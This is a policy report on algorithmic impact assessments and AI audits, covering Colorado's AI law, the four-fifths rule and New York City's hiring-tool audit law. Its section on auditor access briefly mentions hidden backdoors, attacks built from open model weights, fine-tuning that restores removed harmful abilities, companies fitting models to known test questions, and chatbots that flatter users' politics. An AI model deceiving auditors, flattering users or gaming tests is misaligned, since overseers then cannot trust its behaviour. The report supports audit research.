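An assessment can be complete and accurate and still miss the harm that matters most to the people affected. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) explained this in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* by distinguishing harms from impacts. A harm happens to a person, while an "impact" is a measure that assessors construct to stand for harms, so that an organisation can record, compare and act on them. Whoever chooses the measure therefore also decides which harms the organisation will notice.

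An employer might define the impact of its hiring software as the difference between the selection rates of men and women. This measure is useful and fairly easy to calculate, but it would not show that the software rejects people with gaps in their employment. Nor would it show that most large employers in town use the same product, so a person it scores badly struggles to find work anywhere. If the assessment form doesn't cover these problems, the employer can honestly report a low impact.

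Metcalf and colleagues, who did not object to measurement itself, recommended that the people who may be harmed help define the measures. One difficulty is that affected people disagree among themselves, and a regulator needs the same measures everywhere to compare systems. A common list with room for local additions would help, though someone would still have to decide which additions count.

### How a company's interests shape the answers

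Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, argued in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that a company's ordinary priorities influence how it assesses its own systems. A regulator knows far less about a system than the company that built it, so the law has to let the company decide much of what to examine and how. The company's lawyers want to avoid creating evidence for a future lawsuit, and its managers want to release a profitable product. Even if nobody lies, the assessment can therefore concentrate on risks that the company can safely admit and cheaply fix.

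Selbst still saw value in assessments. Even if companies complied only partly and were slow to change their products, regulators could learn from their records what to require next. Selbst also hoped that writing assessments would gradually make the industry more used to answering for its work.

The argument is based on research into how organisations respond to law, including Edelman's studies of employers, not on observation of companies writing AI assessments. It fits what responsible-AI staff have told researchers about launch dates and revenue targets. But it predicts only a tendency, and a company with a strong internal team or a worried customer might behave differently.

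Canada offers a small test of whether regulators learn from the impact assessments they collect. Bitar and colleagues recommended extending the country's rules to decisions about government employees and making departments publish a summary of each peer review. The current rules do both. But Bitar and colleagues traced their concern about employees to academics, journalists, ministers' offices and revelations about AI in government hiring. The government apparently changed its rules more because of outside criticism than because of the five assessments it had collected.

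### Dams and roads

Supporters of assessments argue that writing one makes an organisation think about harm while it can still change its plans, and that it leaves a record others can use later. More than 50 years of environmental assessment provide a test of both ideas.

Serge Taylor studied two US agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, for *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). The agencies brought in environmental specialists to write their environmental statements, and these specialists could press for better projects from the inside. They had influence largely because outside groups could sue, so an engineer who ignored the specialists risked a long delay in court.

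Bradley Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a Smarter NEPA*, pointed to changes in projects that never got a full environmental impact statement. Full statements are slow and expensive, so agencies often add protections until the remaining effects are, in their judgment, too small to require one. By the estimates of the time, agencies wrote about 50,000 shorter assessments a year and only about 500 full statements. Karkkainen saw a benefit in this, but warned that agencies seldom checked later whether the protections worked.

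The statements were less impressive as predictions. *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (Culhane, 1987) compared 239 forecasts from 29 US statements with what later happened. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, but many were too vague to check properly. *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* (Cashmore et al., 2004) reviewed the wider research and found that environmental assessment usually had a modest influence on whether a project went ahead and how its developers designed it.

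Even here, before-and-after comparison is hard, because the US law applied to every federal agency at once and Congress passed major laws on air and water pollution in the same few years. Researchers can trace how a particular dam changed but cannot easily say what the agencies would have built without the law.

Environmental impact assessments probably did change projects, mostly by adjusting them and mostly where someone could punish a bad assessment. AI rules such as Canada's tend to require an assessment without a similar threat of punishment for a bad one. In 2025 the US Supreme Court weakened that threat in environmental law too, by telling judges to defer substantially to agencies over their environmental impact statements.

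### Passports and police cameras

Privacy assessments are a closer comparison, because they also concern information systems. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. A 2002 law required both to assess the effects on privacy. The Department of Homeland Security examined the risks much more seriously than the State Department. It had a privacy office with expert staff and a respected head, while the State Department had nothing comparable. The State Department did add protections against its new passports being read secretly, but chiefly after a public outcry.

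Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they fit Taylor's account of the specialists. A government that wants better AI assessments might get more from funding a small expert team in each department than from adding questions to the form.

A British case shows how a court can use an impact assessment. South Wales Police wrote a data protection assessment for cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list, then used the cameras in public. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the force on several grounds, including that the assessment had not properly dealt with the risks to people's rights. Writing the assessment had not made the police think hard enough beforehand, but the judges could examine it. The force later resumed using the technology under revised policies. Bridges had the support of the campaign group Liberty, and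 few people scored by an algorithm can count on such help.

### A trial design for English health data

The Ada Lovelace Institute tried to design an assessment tied to a real decision. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment: A Case Study in Healthcare* (2022) describes a process for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans from England's health service. Companies and researchers would apply to use the scans to develop AI.

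Each applicant would first write down who might benefit from the proposed system and who might be harmed. Patients and members of the public would then discuss the project with the applicant at a workshop, and the applicant would revise the assessment. A data access committee would read the result and decide whether to release the scans. The health service would publish the completed assessments, and applicants would update them as their projects developed.

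This design addresses several of the weaknesses above. Patients have a say in what counts as a harm, as Metcalf and colleagues wanted, and someone other than the applicant reads the answers. The committee also controls access to data the applicant needs, at a stage when the applicant can still change the plan easily. It has that power only when a developer depends on public data, so the design would not help with hiring software trained on an employer's own records.

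The 2022 report makes a good argument for a particular kind of assessment, but it is a proposal and has no results to show that the assessment works. Researchers could test it quite easily by comparing each application before and after the workshop, counting the refusals, and checking a few years later whether the successful applicants had built what they described.

### Colorado's law that never started

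Colorado could have supplied a before-and-after comparison for private companies. In May 2024 the Colorado General Assembly passed *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law on AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A court would have presumed that a deployer had done so if it had completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year and followed several other rules. The state could have tried to rebut the presumption, but the paperwork would have given deployers an early advantage, much as grievance procedures did in Edelman's court cases.

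The law was due to start on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and lawmakers instead postponed it to 30 June 2026 at a special session that August. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, arguing that it violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which the Senate had passed by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6.

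The new law drops the impact assessments, along with the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk management programmes and the reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy group. The remaining provisions mostly concern individuals. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists a notice that the technology is in use, a plain description of its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, a right to correct wrong data, and a right to ask for human review.

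Businesses had objected mainly to the cost. *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft, adds that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in Colorado. Polis was also concerned about the cost, both to businesses and to state and local governments, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Even Senator Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of the 2024 law, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

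Civil rights and consumer groups split over the replacement. EPIC regretted losing what it called important safety and testing requirements, and complained that the new law exempted many industries and did not let individuals sue. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability rights coalition testified in favour of the bill. Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society asked for amendments, as did the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) reports that a working group that included consumer groups, hospitals and large technology companies had unanimously backed an earlier draft. Some advocates may have preferred a weaker law that would take effect over a stronger one that might not survive the lawsuit and the lobbying.

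The 2024 law had one measurable effect before lawmakers replaced it. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), the state's technology office began cataloguing AI features in government software and evaluating their risk. Because their probation service scores people on risk, the courts got funding for half a post, though they had asked for seven posts. Agencies disagreed about which systems the law covered. The prospect of compulsory assessment therefore made some officials look at what they were using, but there is no record of anyone changing or dropping a system as a result.

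By early December 2026, the 2024 law had never applied, and its replacement was not due to start until 1 January 2027. The attorney general's rules were still in dispute in October. That month, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other groups complained that deployers could use the draft rules to avoid responsibility.

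In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish a duty that binds an organisation from a right that an affected person can invoke. They found that North Carolina agencies have a duty to notify people about AI, but the policy that imposes it expressly creates no enforceable right. Colorado, by contrast, has kept individual rights and dropped the duty to assess. A rejected job applicant there will be able to ask a person to reconsider her case, but she won't be able to tell from her own file whether the software rejects women more often than men, and the new law will not require the employer to find out.

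## How is an AI system audited?

In a simple audit of hiring software, an auditor collects the results for many applicants and checks whether the software rejects women more often than men. More ambitious audits test how a system fails or examine how a company built it.

### Five choices

An auditor first needs a target, which can be the model, the whole system or the organisation. In the hiring example, the model turns each application into a score. The whole system also includes the employer's cut-off and the recruiters who read only the applications above it. The organisation is the employer or the software company, including its rules for buying, testing and correcting such tools. A model that scores men and women alike can still be part of an unfair system, for instance if recruiters make exceptions to the cut-off mostly for men.

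The auditor also needs criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard, or the company's own promises. Some criteria suit audits better than others. Diakopoulos points out that some effects on society become visible only over a long period, so a one-off test will miss them.

Planning an audit also means choosing who does it, how much they may see, and when they do it. An auditor can examine the system's real decisions after launch, but before then has to guess how people will use it. The auditor may also have to repeat the work, because companies keep updating their software.

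These choices produce different kinds of audit. A technical audit tests what the software does, as when researchers in 2018 compared the error rates of face-analysis products across skin colour and sex. A process audit, such as the one for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, examines how an organisation works. A compliance audit checks whether a system or organisation meets legal requirements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the EU's conformity assessment as an example. One audit can combine all three kinds.

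### An audit from the inside

Raji, Smart and colleagues argue for internal audits and set out a five-stage procedure for companies to audit their own products before launch. They borrowed much of it from aerospace, medicine and finance, where audits are routine. They illustrated it with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and software that screens families for signs of child abuse.

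The auditors start with scoping, when they establish what the product is for, which principles the company has promised to follow, and how similar products have turned out elsewhere. They hardly touch the software at this stage, but they write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. The photo booth looks fairly harmless, since the worst likely result is an unhappy customer, but a mistake by the child-abuse detection software could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

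In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built each part of the product and interview them, because decisions that make sense to one engineer can cause problems when combined with another's. They produce a list of the people involved, a diagram of the system and a report on the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard engineering document that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. The photo booth, for example, may exclude some autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common.

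In artifact collection, the auditors gather the records that the engineers should already have written and make a checklist of what exists and what is missing. Two of the most useful records are the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where the training data came from. The photo booth's datasheet records that about 78% of the faces in its data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors know to check whether the booth works for older customers. The auditors can make the team write missing records, though an account written from memory months later is weaker evidence.

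The auditors do most of the testing in the fourth stage. They use their list of possible failures to choose inputs meant to make the product fail. For the child-abuse software, they create profiles of varied families and check whether details linked to race or poverty change the result. They record the test results and draw up a risk chart, which rates each risk as high, medium or low based on its likelihood and severity.

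In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix what they can. They write a summary report and assemble a design history file that would let someone reconstruct the main decisions later. The photo booth's makers might retrain the model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the smile trigger. The company might suspend or cancel the child-abuse project.

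Both projects are imaginary, so they show how the procedure works but give no evidence that a real company would drop a profitable product because of it. The procedure also doesn't specify how small a gap in performance has to be, for example if the smile detector works better for young customers than for old ones. Raji and colleagues say only that the field could develop thresholds, as safety engineers have done for physical risks. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible because companies rarely share the results.

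### An audit without the company's help

Outsiders can test many products by using them. One method, matched test profiles, is older than AI. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each CV a name common among either white or Black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

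An auditor could test hiring software the same way. The auditor would write realistic applications, make two versions of each that differ only in a detail that indicates the applicant's sex, and send both to the same employers. The auditor would then compare how often each version led to an interview.

Researchers have automated this method for websites. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta programmed simulated users to visit job sites and told Google that half were men and half were women. Google then showed the "men" adverts for a service that coached people for jobs paying over $200,000 1,852 times, and showed them to the "women" 318 times. But they could not tell whether Google's software, the advertiser's instructions or other users' behaviour had caused the difference.

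In data donation, real users volunteer to install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, or they download their own records and hand them over. Diakopoulos notes that this gives a more realistic picture than simulated users can. The data are also harder to interpret, because volunteers may not be typical and differ from one another in many ways. With hiring software, rejected applicants would have more reason to volunteer than successful ones, which would distort any estimate of the rejection rate.

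Hiring software is particularly hard for outsiders to audit. They see an invitation or a rejection but not the score, so they cannot separate the software's effect from the recruiter's. The software may flag near-identical test applications as duplicates, and a fictitious applicant cannot take a video interview. A fairly large test also wastes real employers' time.

Auditors also face legal risks, because many websites' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, ended a study of Instagram in 2021 after Facebook accused it of breaching those terms, although about 1,500 volunteers had agreed to share their data. In the United States, academics who wanted to test job sites with fake profiles went to court to find out whether this would be a crime. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that breaking a site's terms would not in itself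 violate the main federal law on computer crime. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, and a small research group may not be able to afford to defend itself even if it would win.

### The four-fifths calculation

Someone with the employer's records can measure the gap directly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women.

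- Men's selection rate: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5
- Women's selection rate: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4
- Women's impact ratio: 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The men's impact ratio is 1 because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate, which is theirs. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disproportionately excludes a group. This tool just passes. If it had advanced one fewer woman, the women's ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

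A result that depends on one person is not very informative. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap of ten or more about one time in six. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.8, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

The ratio is much less reliable in smaller samples. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the tool advances five men and four women. The ratio is again 0.8, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 1, and advancing one fewer would lower it to 0.6. A fair tool that gives every applicant a 50% chance of advancing would break the four-fifths rule more than half the time with groups of ten, and about one time in nine with groups of 100.

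Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations and likewise found frequent false alarms when the groups did not really differ. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* concludes that the rule also misses many real cases of discrimination. The regulation allows for both errors. A gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a gap that fails may not count if it is based on small numbers.

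The employer's cut-off also changes the ratio. In the table below, the software's scores for 200 people stay the same and only the cut-off changes.

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 72 | 0.90 |
| At the median score | 55 | 45 | 0.82 |
| Moderate | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| High | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |

Women score only slightly lower on average in this example, but a small difference in averages often becomes a large difference among the top scorers. A software company could therefore truthfully report a ratio of 0.82 while an employer with a high cut-off gets 0.60. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools have this weakness, because when a tool gives scores, auditors count the applicants above the median, whatever cut-off an employer uses.

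Missing information can matter as much. Suppose 30 more people applied without stating their sex. If all 30 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 out of 130 and the ratio would drop to 0.62. If it had advanced all 30, the ratio would be 1.08, in women's favor. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the range this way, though they accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. But an auditor who leaves them out also makes an assumption, that they fared much like everyone else.

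### What a good ratio can hide

An impact ratio does not measure validity, which here means whether people with high scores would do the job better. With enough applicants, an employer that picked by lottery would have a ratio close to 1, even though a lottery is useless for selecting better workers.

The impact ratio also doesn't show whether the software's mistakes harm one group more than another. Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 60 of the 100 women could do the job well, and the software advances 50 of each. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But the 50 men might include 48 good candidates, while the 50 women include only 30. The software would have rejected 20% of the capable men and 50% of the capable women. An auditor needs to know who was capable to calculate these error rates, and employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

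The calculation also covers only groups recorded in the data. Employers often ask applicants about sex and race but know much less about disability or pregnancy, so a tool that marks down people with a speech impairment could pass every test. Broad categories can also hide a problem. A tool might treat women and Black applicants reasonably well overall while rejecting most Black women.

Despite these weaknesses, the ratio is an easy way to decide where to look more closely. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on discrimination at work, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law on adverse impact could apply to AI selection tools.

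The rule may soon disappear from federal guidance. It is part of a set of guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which interprets the law for the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. In a summary of the opinion, the Justice Department argues that they pushed employers towards racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House, for review, a plan to withdraw guidelines on hiring. According to the law firm Ogletree, the government's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January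 2027.

The calculation would still have some use if the guidelines were withdrawn. The opinion leaves the Civil Rights Act unchanged, and people can still bring private claims and claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But under the Justice Department's reading, someone who sues must prove that a specific practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer with less unequal results. An impact ratio can't establish either point, so an auditor would have to compare the tool with other ways of selecting people, which takes much more access to the employer and its software.

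### How much an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The table applies them to the hiring software.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The chance to enter applications and see the scores | Whether changing a name changes the score |
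| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | How close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training | Whether it has learned to guess an applicant's sex from other details |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the results of internal tests and help from staff | Whether it learned from biased hiring decisions, and what managers knew |

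The last level is independent of the others, because an auditor could read every document without being allowed to run the model, or have the weights without knowing what data the model was trained on.

One argument against relying on queries alone is that a model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, and some faults appear only with rare ones. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Auditors can therefore find faults with queries but can't rule them out. A company that knows the test questions can also correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain an answer is little help, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the answer.

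With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of 2023, by using this technique on open models, whose weights they had. Having the weights also lets an auditor retrain a model on a few new examples, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to remove.

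Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot could find no flattery in many conversations and still be unable to rule it out in the next one. With white-box access, the auditor could also check whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model has nothing to base the flattery on. Finding no trace would be stronger evidence than the conversations alone, though the methods for reading internal activity are imperfect.

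Auditors can find problems in documents and data that no test of the model would reveal. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets have found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also use records of internal tests to learn what the company already knew and how it responded.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to queries and argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, with more where the purpose of the audit requires it. Query results show how the system itself behaves, whereas a flaw in the training data may not affect its behaviour. The same test can also be used on different products and after a redesign, and it reveals few trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that queries do not reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

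They suggest deciding how much access is enough by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the hiring tool treats men and women equally, and decides how often it is acceptable to accuse a fair tool or clear an unfair one. These choices determine how much evidence the auditor needs. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40% takes nearly 400 applicants of each sex, so the audit of 200 people was too small to detect such a gap reliably.

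The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues focus mostly on rare and dangerous failures in powerful models, and their argument is convincing for those. An auditor calculating an impact ratio does not need the model's weights but does need records of real applicants, which black-box access does not provide either. It would be sensible for auditing rules to specify access according to what the audit has to establish, and for every audit report to state what access the auditor had.

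### Trade secrets and leaks

Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access. A competitor could profit from leaked weights or code, and criminals could use a stolen model without its safeguards. Training data and applicants' records may contain personal information, and data protection law restricts sharing it. Both sides also have to spend time and money on a close inspection.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors send in tests that use the weights without copying them. Auditors can first develop these tests on a mock version of the model. Some results would still let a skilled auditor reconstruct parts of the model, so somebody would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe. Designing such a system is still a research problem.

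Alternatively, auditors can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules can add legal penalties, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that such rules could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly that posed by the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They are less sure that companies could get outside auditors to follow security rules as reliably as employees do without legal backing.

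These measures address much of the security objection, at least for large developers that can afford them, but they don't give a company any reason to invite scrutiny that might embarrass it. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and expect developers to keep limiting what auditors see unless the law requires more access.

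## What happens when the law makes audits compulsory?

Two laws have required audits for long enough to show what happens. New York City's Local Law 144 has covered hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act has covered the largest online platforms since August 2023.

### What New York asks of employers

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.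 Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.4 can keep using the tool under this law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law relies on publicity instead. In theory, applicants avoid employers with biased tools, and employers respond by buying fairer ones.

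Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The software in the earlier example would probably be covered, because a score below the cut-off was enough to reject the applicant. If recruiters read every application and gave the score no more weight than the CV, the same software would need no audit. An applicant cannot see how recruiters weigh a score, and the law gives her no formal way to challenge an employer's view that it is exempt.

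### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' profiles on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The results were hardly better among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, which had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents.

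The roughly 95% of employers for which the researchers found no audit report may or may not have been breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be waiting for an auditor. It might also be hiding a bad result, or have posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

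The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so the study offers little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. But the study is good evidence that ordinary applicants would struggle to use the audits. Students who found nothing had often clicked through well over a dozen pages. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

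Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. This gap shows how little of the industry the published audits cover, but it doesn't measure how many companies break the law, because much of that software may fall outside it.

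The city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues made their own permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they had saved it properly.

### What the published ratios leave out

Leaving out applicants who do not state their sex or race can turn a failing ratio into a passing one, even if those applicants do not all belong to the same group.

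Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women state their sex, and the software advances 500 of the men and 450 of the women. Another 400 applicants leave the question blank, and the software advances 160 of them. The published audit excludes these 400. The table shows what the ratio would be if half of them were men and half were women.

| Applicants who left the question blank | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
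|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.50 | 450 ÷ 1,000 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Included: 80 men and 80 women advanced | 580 ÷ 1,200 = 0.48 | 530 ÷ 1,200 = 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Included: 120 men and 40 women advanced | 620 ÷ 1,200 = 0.52 | 490 ÷ 1,200 = 0.41 | 0.79 |

The employer would publish 0.90 in all three cases. In the last case the true ratio is below 0.8, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Only a large difference among the 400 would produce that result, but an auditor who does not know their sex cannot rule it out. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after allowing for missing data, the tools in the published audits could often be violating the rule. This means the audits do not rule out violations, though the tools may in fact comply.

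Some audits use no data from real applicants. When an employer has too few records for a statistically significant result, the city's rules allow "test data", which can mean any data other than records of the tool's actual use. An auditor might run the software on invented CVs. The resulting ratio describes the invented applicants, who may differ from the people who apply for the job. Using test data also gives a software company some room to choose data that produces a favourable ratio. Gerchick and colleagues count problematic uses of test data among the main weaknesses of the audits.

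Employers that use the same software can also pool their records. Suppose one employer advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while a smaller one advances 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. The smaller employer's ratio is 0.4, but the pooled ratio is 0.94. A woman applying to the smaller employer could not tell from the pooled figure how uneven its recruitment was.

Auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, to avoid misleading results from tiny samples. But these exclusions removed about a fifth of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

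### Why nearly every tool passed

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the Cornell study examined were below 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. The Cornell team also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

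An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. The law offers employers no protection in return for publishing. The interviews and the pattern of ratios don't prove that employers are hiding bad audits on a large scale, but together they make the published results a poor guide to hiring software in general. If federal agencies abandon the four-fifths rule, as they plan to, employers may have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, although applicants could still sue.

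### The Comptroller's test calls

None of these researchers could demand an employer's records. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law but was poorly prepared to do so. Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department was not "a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The department took what she called an "education-first" approach and mostly waited for complaints.

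The department received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology vendor. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, which found one reason for the low number. When auditors called 311, the city's hotline, to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

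Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. Applicants who never get the required notice won't know to complain, so enforcement that relies on complaints works worst against the employers that comply least.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it made little use of either.

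According to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells such audits, the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. This also meant that the review could not show how many other companies should have published an audit but had not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to train staff, track complaints properly and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

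Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it can act without a complaint and rarely does. Either way, its staff can read employers' websites, as the students did.

### A new commissioner

In 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff, and Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's warning to clients that November, describes a more aggressive agency with a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy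 emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

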